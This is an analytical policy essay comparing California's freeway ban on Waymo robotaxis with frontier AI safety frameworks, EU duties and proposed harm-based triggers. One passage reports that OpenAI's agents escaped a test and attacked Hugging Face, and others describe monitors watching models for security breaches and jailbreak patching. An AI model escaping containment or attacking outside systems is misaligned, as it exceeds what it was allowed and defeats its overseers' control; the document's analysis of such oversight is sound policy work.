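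The California DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the company's safety case. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to show in the safety case that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The company also has to cover its software, cybersecurity and daily operations, state its expected fleet size, and explain how it investigates incidents. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review the case.

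California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes for which a company with a deployment permit needs approval. They include new areas, new types of road, different hours, new vehicle models and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. For light vehicles, each application requires at least 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Adding cars of an approved model is not on the list, so a company can enlarge its fleet without the DMV's approval, although the DMV can order it to shrink the fleet.

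The regulation does anticipate trouble with construction. Applicants have to name the conditions in which their vehicles can't drive reliably, and construction zones are among the examples. But the DMV gets no routine count of how often deployed cars enter one by mistake:

| Information | When the DMV receives it |
|---|---|
| Miles driven, and vehicles stuck in a traffic lane | Every quarter |
| Crashes | On the schedule for federal crash reports |
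| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority |
| Hard braking | With the first application to deploy, for the previous 12 months |
| Entry into a closed construction zone | No routine report |

Hard braking is a leading indicator, so it is odd that the deployment rules require companies to report it only before they carry paying passengers, when their fleets are smaller. The police notices, which began on July 1, partly make up for this, but only if an officer sees the car. The DMV can also demand information about any credible report, including one it finds online.

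### A judgment instead of a number

The DMV can limit the number of cars in an area, the places, road types and weather they drive in, and their hours. It can also require a safety driver. The press release adds speed limits, which the regulation doesn't mention but allows, because its list is open-ended. No crash rate or incident count triggers any of these powers. The legal tests are in words:

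| | With notice | Immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety test | The vehicles pose an unreasonable risk | The vehicles pose an imminent hazard |
| Warning to the company | 30 days | None |
| If the company objects | It can ask for a hearing before the order takes effect | It gets a hearing within 21 days of asking, and the order stays in force |

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The rules do define an imminent hazard as a condition in which a severe injury is substantially likely unless the company restricts or stops operations before anyone can finish investigating. That definition allows the DMV to act on incomplete evidence, but "substantial likelihood" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance.

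The difference in notice helps explain why the DMV used the words "imminent hazard" in November. If it had found only an unreasonable risk, it would normally have had to give Waymo 30 days' warning, so an order dated November 11 would have taken effect on December 11. To keep the cars off freeways that week, the department needed a ground for immediate action, and imminent hazard was the only one that fitted.

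The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't define what should satisfy it. A company can challenge the order only before the DMV's director or a hearing officer from the department's own staff, which is quick but not very independent.

### Two stoppages in six months

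Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars entered construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to a federal count in Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The California DMV later singled out incidents on May 18. One passenger posted that a car had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

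Waymo had suspended freeway rides by May 22. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update that changed how the cars recognize scenes and choose routes, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). On July 29, Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the cars were starting to return to freeways.

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this happened on Interstate 280, and describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

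On November 11, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways under both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It had offered freeway rides in five of the areas where it operates: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto counts 13 operating areas in total (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), while Potter counts 15.

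The order became public on November 17. By the next day, the DMV had given no timetable for lifting it, and Waymo had not said how long its wider pause would last.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Incidents of May 18 to the first pause | 4 days at most |
| First pause to the return | About 10 weeks |
| Recall to the return | About 6 weeks |
| Return to the incursion of November 5 | 14 weeks |
| That incursion to the DMV's order | 6 days |
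| The order to its publication | 6 days |

The six-day response was fast. A quarterly report covering November 5 would not have been due until December 31, eight weeks after the incident, and would not have had to mention the incursion.

The response in spring looks slower when measured from the earliest incursions instead of the ones on May 18. The 13 cases between April 1 and about May 20 averaged one about every four days. If they were evenly spread, and counted wherever they happened, a California rule requiring a stop after three incursions in a month would have taken effect in mid-April, about five weeks before Waymo paused. The rule would have worked only if the company had to report each case within days.

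A numerical trigger would not have covered every problem, though. Few people writing a permit would have thought to count attempts to pass a police traffic break. The DMV could cite that incident among its reasons because its powers don't depend on a list of indicators. California would do best to keep those powers and add a fixed trigger for construction zones, now that it knows about the problem.

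Publication was the weakest part of the DMV's response. Article 3.8 does not require the department to publish a restriction. Passengers were not at risk during the six days because Waymo had already stopped the rides. But cars from the same maker were on freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas until November 11, and officials there had reason to want to know at once what California had found.

Accounts also differ on who stopped the cars in May. Potter describes a pause by the company. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), refers to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. If the DMV restricted the cars in May, it presumably also had to accept the evidence for letting them back.

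### How a safer fleet can be an imminent hazard

According to company figures reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

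These figures are compatible with the DMV's finding, because a hazard that affects few miles may barely change the average. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. If the cars drove one mile in every 10,000 near a freeway construction zone, or about 27,000 miles, and were 100 times as likely per mile to injure someone there as elsewhere, that would add about two injury crashes. The total would be 184, and Waymo could still report 82 percent fewer than human drivers.

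Waymo says the November incursions caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count as injury crashes even if Waymo extended its figures to November. The crash rate stays the same whether a car drives through an empty part of a closure or passes a meter from a worker.

A few harmless incursions also don't show that the next one will be harmless. Even if nobody was hurt in the 13 spring cases or by the three cars on Route 101, those 16 entries would be consistent with a chance of serious injury as high as one in six per entry. The true chance is probably much lower, but the DMV couldn't learn that from the record. It could see that the cars were entering places where people work on foot, and that an earlier repair had not stopped them.

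Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" in the statement Potter quotes, while Groveman described "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. Both descriptions are partly right, because the incidents were rare compared with the distance Waymo drives but had a common pattern. Since the cars share software, three cars making the same mistake at the same closure are much stronger evidence of a shared fault than three unrelated errors would be. For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't treat the three mistakes as independent events in a statistical test.

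Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the averages also call for caution because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks a company that wants to expand should be "magnitudes safer".

Measured by injury crashes, Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as human drivers. A tenfold improvement would require a 90 percent reduction, which Waymo has reached for serious crashes but not for all injury crashes. Reimer's standard seems too strict as a condition for all growth because, at the overall rates, about three more injury crashes happen for every million miles that people drive instead of Waymo's cars. It makes more sense to let a company whose cars are already safer than human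 drivers grow, except in conditions where the cars have a known, unrepaired fault.

### Whether the limit was narrow enough

The DMV came close to that approach. It did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million rides a week across all its markets. Waymo can keep testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel to collect the evidence it needs to resume service there. Suspending Waymo statewide for a fault the DMV had found on freeways would have removed a service that prevents injuries.

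A narrower ban, covering only construction zones, would have depended on the cars recognizing those zones, which was the ability in doubt. A list of planned closures would help, but it wouldn't include a lane that a crew had just closed. A limit on hours might work if most closures are at night, but the DMV would first need to know when each incursion happened. Banning the cars from Route 101 alone would have made little sense, since nothing suggests that the fault depends on the road.

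The traffic break raises the opposite concern, that the limit was too narrow. Misreading cones and trying to pass police may both result from a failure to recognize that people have temporarily changed how the road works, which they also do on city streets. Speed is the best reason for limiting only freeway driving, because a car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25. The DMV should still ask Waymo how often its cars enter closures on city streets, and add a limit there if it happens too often.

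The freeway ban does some harm because some passengers will switch to human drivers, who crash more often. Freeways generally have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets, so the switch probably adds fewer than three crashes per million miles. That harm is reasonable to accept for a few months, but it would become harder to justify if the ban lasted for years after Waymo had fixed the fault.

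California can restrict Waymo only within the state, and some of the spring incursions happened in Phoenix. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere to evaluate its performance, according to a company statement that Claims Journal reported. Without this voluntary pause, the same software could have kept driving passengers past construction crews in Arizona.

### Cruise in 2023 and the growth of fleets

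The DMV's limits on Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, show why the type of limit matters. Waymo and Cruise had both held deployment permits since September 30, 2021 (California DMV, 2021). In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation. In October, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

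Halving the fleet reduced the chances for something to go wrong, but the remaining cars ran the same software. The freeway ban on Waymo keeps its cars out of the setting where the DMV found the fault. A fleet cut is more useful when nobody knows the cause of a fault, or when the company's staff can't support so many cars.

The two cases also differed in honesty. The DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which remains a ground for immediate suspension under the 2026 rules. Misrepresentation is a good reason for a broad response, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of one fault can't rely on its data to design a narrow limit. The suspension also proved hard to reverse. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

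The California Public Utilities Commission also had some control over growth, because a company needs its authorization to carry paying passengers. San Francisco's transport agencies urged the commission in early 2023 to expand driverless service in limited steps, but that August it allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

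The DMV and the commission still divide authority over Waymo's service. On November 21, 2025, the DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, which in Northern California had been restricted to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. CBS News reported that service in San Diego still depended on the commission, and Waymo filed a further request with the commission, *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), in January 2026. Waymo had also begun freeway rides that November. It therefore expanded to a new type of road and gained a larger permitted area within a month, and no fixed rule made either expansion depend on results from the other. Boeing's production increased in smaller steps, and the company had to hold each rate before moving to the next.

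### Whether Waymo returned too soon

The software update may well have helped, although the incursion in November makes the return in July look like a mistake. If the cars had kept entering construction zones about once every four days, they would have done so about 26 more times in the 99 days between July 29 and November 5. News reports describe only one such event in that time, involving three cars.

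That comparison overstates the update's effect. Waymo restored freeway service gradually, so its cars probably encountered fewer closures at first. According to Sataua, the DMV also said that the cars had continued to enter construction zones despite the changes, so some cases may never have reached the news. Most likely, the update made incursions much rarer but did not remove the cause.

Neither the DMV nor Waymo published a standard for judging whether that was good enough to resume service. A large reduction would be a fair reason to resume after a minor fault, but this fault could kill a road worker, so Waymo should have had to show that an incursion was very unlikely across the whole fleet. By that standard the return was premature, mainly because Waymo had too little evidence. Waiting until September with the same tests would not have changed that.

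A slower return would not have solved this either. If the full fleet had one incursion in 99 days, a fleet a tenth the size would take nearly three years on average to have one. A small fleet could have run all autumn without an incursion even if the repair had failed, and people would have taken this as proof that it had worked. Hysteresis has the same limitation here, because the count is normally zero and the DMV can't require a much lower one before lifting the ban. To learn more quickly, Waymo has to send its test cars to closures on purpose.

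### What would justify a second return

Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV would need a numerical standard for "reliably", with exposure measured by the number of closures the cars encounter rather than the miles they drive. A car could drive 25,000 freeway miles, the minimum for a new type of road, and pass only a handful of closures.

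Suppose Waymo's freeway fleet would pass 100 closures a day. If its cars wrongly entered one in 1,000, that would happen about every ten days, which is too often. At one in 50,000, it would happen about every 500 days. By the rule of three, proving that lower rate directly would require passing 150,000 closures without entering one, which would take more than four years.

Waymo could reach that point much sooner with two separate safeguards. The car's software might miss one closure in 1,000. A second system could use live information from the state's transportation department and other Waymo cars to keep cars away from closures, and might miss one in 50. If the two fail independently, both would miss about one closure in 50,000. Testing would take 3,000 closures for the software and 150 for the second system.

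Testers would need to check separately whether the two safeguards fail independently. A crew that closes a lane in an emergency may set out fewer cones and have no time to report the closure, so both safeguards could fail together. Testers should therefore include many sudden closures. They should also use different sites, because 3,000 trips past one set of cones would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle another.

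Real traffic breaks are too rare for this method. The Highway Patrol could stage traffic breaks on a closed road, varying the number of police vehicles, the weather and the traffic. Waymo should also replay the November incidents and all the spring cases in simulation. Its engineers will have designed the repair around those cases, so passing these replays is a minimum, and outside experts should choose most of the test closures.

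If Waymo passes, the DMV could replace the ban with a narrower restriction. It might allow a limited number of cars on a few freeways at times when no roadwork is scheduled. Waymo would have to report any entry into a closure within 24 hours, and after a single entry it would have to put safety drivers back in every freeway car until investigators found the cause. A one-event trigger suits this fault because Waymo has already repaired it once and because the cars could still use freeways with someone at the wheel, though such a trigger would be far too sensitive for minor crashes.

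## How frontier AI safety frameworks compare

California restricted Waymo because of what its cars had done on public roads. Companies that build the most capable AI models make most of their safety decisions before release, based on tests of the model. Each publishes a framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those abilities should have. Three of the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks mainly set conditions for releasing a model, and none specifies how much harm a released model can cause before the company has to reduce access to it.

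### From evaluation to release

All three companies test a new model to see how close it is to a capability threshold. If it has reached one, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against model theft. Senior people then decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders make the decision.

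Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before the model's general release.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after installing the required safeguards and testing the model again to confirm that it didn't need stronger ones. Version 3.0 replaced this rule in February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

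Anthropic's policy now requires it to delay a model in two situations that depend on competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their safety.

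Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but it means the required delay disappears when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations. OpenAI also takes competitors' actions into account. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another could all lower their standards together.

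### What the companies do after release

| | Before release | After release | Measured result in use that must reduce access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assesses the model against four kinds of threshold | Publishes a risk report every three to six months | None |
| OpenAI | Tests for High and Critical ability and reviews safeguards | Reassesses a model if the conditions of its deployment change significantly | None |
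| Google DeepMind | Reviews a safety case for a model at a critical level | May update the safety case and safeguards after monitoring | None |

Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it has released to the public. The reports have to describe the company's safeguards, explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, and disclose noteworthy departures from the practices in the last report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the justification depends heavily on the risks that other developers would pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, also have to approve the report.

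A report can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A problem that appeared just after one report's cutoff date could therefore go unreported for about seven months, until the next report. Anthropic can act sooner, and it has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require a faster response to a rise in misuse.

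The main conclusions are also hard to use as triggers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known faults in its models' aims as "low" and some unknown faults as "very unlikely". These judgments may be fair, but nobody can say in advance what evidence would change "low" to a rating that requires a restriction.

Companies do respond to problems that arise while a model is in use. For example, Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes plans from October 2024 under which staff who discover a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) start work on a patch. If they can't patch it at once, they can change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. These steps are a form of recalibration, and the plans don't reduce the number of people with access while staff look for a solution. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding.

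OpenAI has a stricter rule for its internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's more capable models during training and during tests with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

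This trigger makes stopping the default. It would be harder to apply to a public service, where one pause could interrupt millions of people, but OpenAI could pause a single account or tool instead. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

### Two thresholds reached in 2026

OpenAI introduced that rule after its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical threshold for hacking. For two weeks, the company paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release next. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many research tasks were waiting for more secure computers.

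On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The framework explains part of OpenAI's response, because it requires safeguards during development for a model at Critical. But real misconduct had exposed a danger that the capability thresholds alone didn't cover. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the attack, before it had decided that Astra might be Critical, and later wrote that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

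Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it concerns the pace of progress. It applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also applies if AI abilities improve at twice the normal rate, AI's own work is plausibly a major cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. If normal progress equals a ninefold increase in computing power each year, twice that rate would equal an 81-fold (9²) increase each year.

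In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how close the company had come to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's stock market filings, reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would be a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two, so whether the company had crossed the threshold was a matter of judgment.

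Zinner quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Allowing for expectations is sensible, because Anthropic had admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because outsiders can test a measured rate against data, while METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

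Meeting the threshold doesn't limit the use of any model. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, logs of all its critical development work, and more thorough tests of its models' conduct. If it removes important information from a risk report on models that meet the threshold, it also has to get an outside review of that report.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident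 had prompted the delay. The delay may do a lot of good, but Anthropic itself decides when it starts and ends.

### Similar hacking ability, different rules

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how much a company's formal duties depend on the wording of its framework. In its comparison of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, only OpenAI's framework had a hacking threshold that required safeguards, even though Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 test runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. These results don't show that Mythos Preview was better at hacking, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in six by chance.

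Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that advanced hacking could pose serious risks but that the right threshold wasn't yet clear. Version 3.0 didn't mention hacking. The current version has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for untrustworthy AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but still none for hacking. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still lists that version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

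The policy's other thresholds still applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also free to restrict the model voluntarily, and had added a sentence to the policy on April 2 to make that clearer. But when a restriction is voluntary, customers and competitors cannot predict when the company would impose another one, or what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction.

The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that can automate a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws. Two successes in ten runs meet the first criterion only if the test network was as well defended as a real target. OpenAI classed the model as High, so its rules for that level applied either way.

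A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold only if it would cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's if defenders could stop most of the attacks it made possible.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes translating all such wording into expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose criminals attack some kind of business 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model lets them make 1,500 attempts a year and raises their success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $45 million, of which $25 million is due to the model.

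Small improvements can have large effects because an attack usually has several stages, and all of them have to work. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of success at each of five stages succeeds overall about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if the chance at each stage is 80 percent.

The method then multiplies the result by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public access and lower for access limited to selected users, and it can be above 1 if the weights are published. If the multiplier for vetted users were 0.1, the extra harm in the example would fall from $25 million to $2.5 million. The threshold therefore accounts for deployment scale, which the companies' own definitions of dangerous ability mostly leave out.

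The study's numbers are its weak point, since it describes its success rates, attack volumes and release multipliers as illustrative guesses and found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. It uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that added 1 percent to the central figure would cause $5 billion of harm a year, but the increase would be undetectable in a total that uncertain. A trigger for hacking would therefore have to use a measure tied more directly to the model, such as confirmed attacks in which criminals used it.

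### How well the frameworks link risk to safeguards

To assess what the frameworks commit companies to, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Under their ideal framework, a company states the maximum risk it will accept, explains why its paired thresholds for danger and safeguards keep the risk below that level, and pauses if it can't meet a safeguard threshold.

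Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
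| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks, including paired thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies can't solve the problem by borrowing from each other, because even their best practices combined would score lowest on the part that contains the paired thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated limit on risk, a company can't show that its safeguards are strong enough.

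The study measured companies' written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it promises, so a low score doesn't prove that it is careless. Scoring also involved judgment, and the researchers gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. Anthropic's 34 percent is for a policy it has since rewritten. The new policy has more regular reporting but weaker promises to delay, so it could score higher or lower.

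*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that METR found conditions for halting deployment in 9 of 12 AI safety policies and for halting development in 8. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for the most important actions, including a pause, and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

### Frameworks and performance triggers

| | Company frameworks | Performance triggers |
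|---|---|---|
| What people measure | A model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Harm and near misses, divided by exposure |
| When | Mostly before release, then at intervals | Throughout use |
| Who measures | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The operator, ideally with an outside audit |
| What changes | Safeguards, the release date or who gets access | The number of users, places or tasks |
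| Whether it can be reversed | Yes for a hosted model, but not after the developer publishes the weights | Yes for the limit, but not for harm that has already happened |
| Who can enforce it | Mostly the company, with some legal backing | The regulator that issued the permit |

The enforcement gap is narrowing. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear, and vague commitments are hard to violate. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November public share offering.

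Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators may see problems that a published report leaves out. Under the company's policy, though, outside reviewers can criticize a decision but can't stop it.

Gates are necessary where a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody releases a pathogen that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which no city would accept from a taxi fleet. But the chance of ten years passing without such an attack would be 99.9 percent, and anyone judging the model by its record would call it safe.

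The main objection to deployment limits based on safety tests is that they can respond only to problems the tests reveal. Safeguards may work less well with real users than in tests, and new tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. A failure too rare to appear in a few thousand tests can also happen many times in a million real requests.

Both arguments are right, but they apply to different events. The gate has to deal with the catastrophe itself, while a trigger can respond to the failures that come before it. For example, a developer could promise that after one confirmed case of its model giving real help with a biological weapon, it would let only vetted biologists use the model for advanced work in biology until it had fixed the weakness and outsiders had tested the repair. Developers already look for these cases, but the frameworks don't commit them to reducing access when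 they find one.

### Staged access as a limit on scale

Developers sometimes release a model to a small group of users first. In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. This gave defenders a head start, because a criminal who wanted to use the model would have had to break into one of those organizations or steal it.

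A review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That supports a cautious start, since exploiting flaws is the more dangerous ability. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

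This resembles Utah's phases for prescription renewals. But patients in Utah's first phase are probably much like those in its last, while the organizations in Project Glasswing were chosen because they were trustworthy. Their good conduct is therefore very weak evidence of what strangers would attempt. A small release can show whether a model makes mistakes or damages systems by accident, but to learn about misuse, the developer has to pay people to attack the safeguards.

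Trusted-access programs keep this kind of limit in place after general release. Everyone can use the model, but only people the developer has vetted can use its most sensitive abilities. Anthropic's policy allows it to exempt trusted users from some filters, and it earlier planned to judge applicants by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. A vetted security researcher can then use the model to test an attack that it would refuse to help an unvetted user with.

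An access program for vetted users is well suited to a trigger because the developer can change its size quickly. If 1 in 500 vetted accounts turned out to belong to a criminal, the developer could stop admitting people and check everyone again. The developer would need to count accounts as well as requests, since someone using one stolen account could do most of the harm.

Governments can also restrict access. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which the US government can examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many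 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which shows that a government can shut off a hosted model and let it return without destroying the developer. Its serious flaw as a model for other schemes is that the public had no threshold to compare the decision with, and in November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the testing arrangement works. A developer can't design a safer model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government would treat a competitor the same way.

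### EU duties that grow with scale

European law lets an AI model grow and gives its provider more duties as it does, whereas a taxi permit limits growth until the operator has shown that it is safe. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly because of its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Digital Services Act similarly gives online platforms extra duties at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

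Providers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which requires them to give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law.

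The code comes closer to a performance trigger than the companies' own frameworks do. A provider has to update its report on a model, and reassess the risks as needed, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. The code gives these examples:

| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| The model changes | More training, new tools or more computing power for its answers |
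| Its use changes | A company builds it into a new kind of product |
| Something goes wrong | A serious incident or near miss, with this model or a similar one |
| The earlier tests become less reliable | Researchers show that a test misses the danger |

If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. Including near misses is a strength. Including similar models is also a strength, because all the other companies can learn from one company's accident.

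If a provider finds after release that a model's risk is no longer acceptable, the code requires it to act, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the provider first has to decide that the incident was serious enough to weaken its case, and then that the remaining risk is unacceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The code sets no threshold for either decision, such as a number of incidents or a rate of misuse. Regulators could add one without changing the rest of the code, for instance by requiring a reassessment within 30 days whenever confirmed misuse doubled over a quarter. Growth in the number of users could also trigger a reassessment. A model that passed its tests with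 100,000 users may have 100 million a year later, and if misuse per user stayed the same, there would be 1,000 times as much misuse.

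## Proposals for triggers across the whole AI industry

The companies' frameworks and the EU's code mostly deal with one developer or one model at a time, so they can miss harm that adds up across the industry. Suppose ten companies each have to cut access if criminals misuse their models more than 20 times a month. If every company has 15 cases, all ten are within the limit, but the total is 150 cases a month. If ten more companies enter the market with the same record, the total rises to 300, and no company has to cut access.

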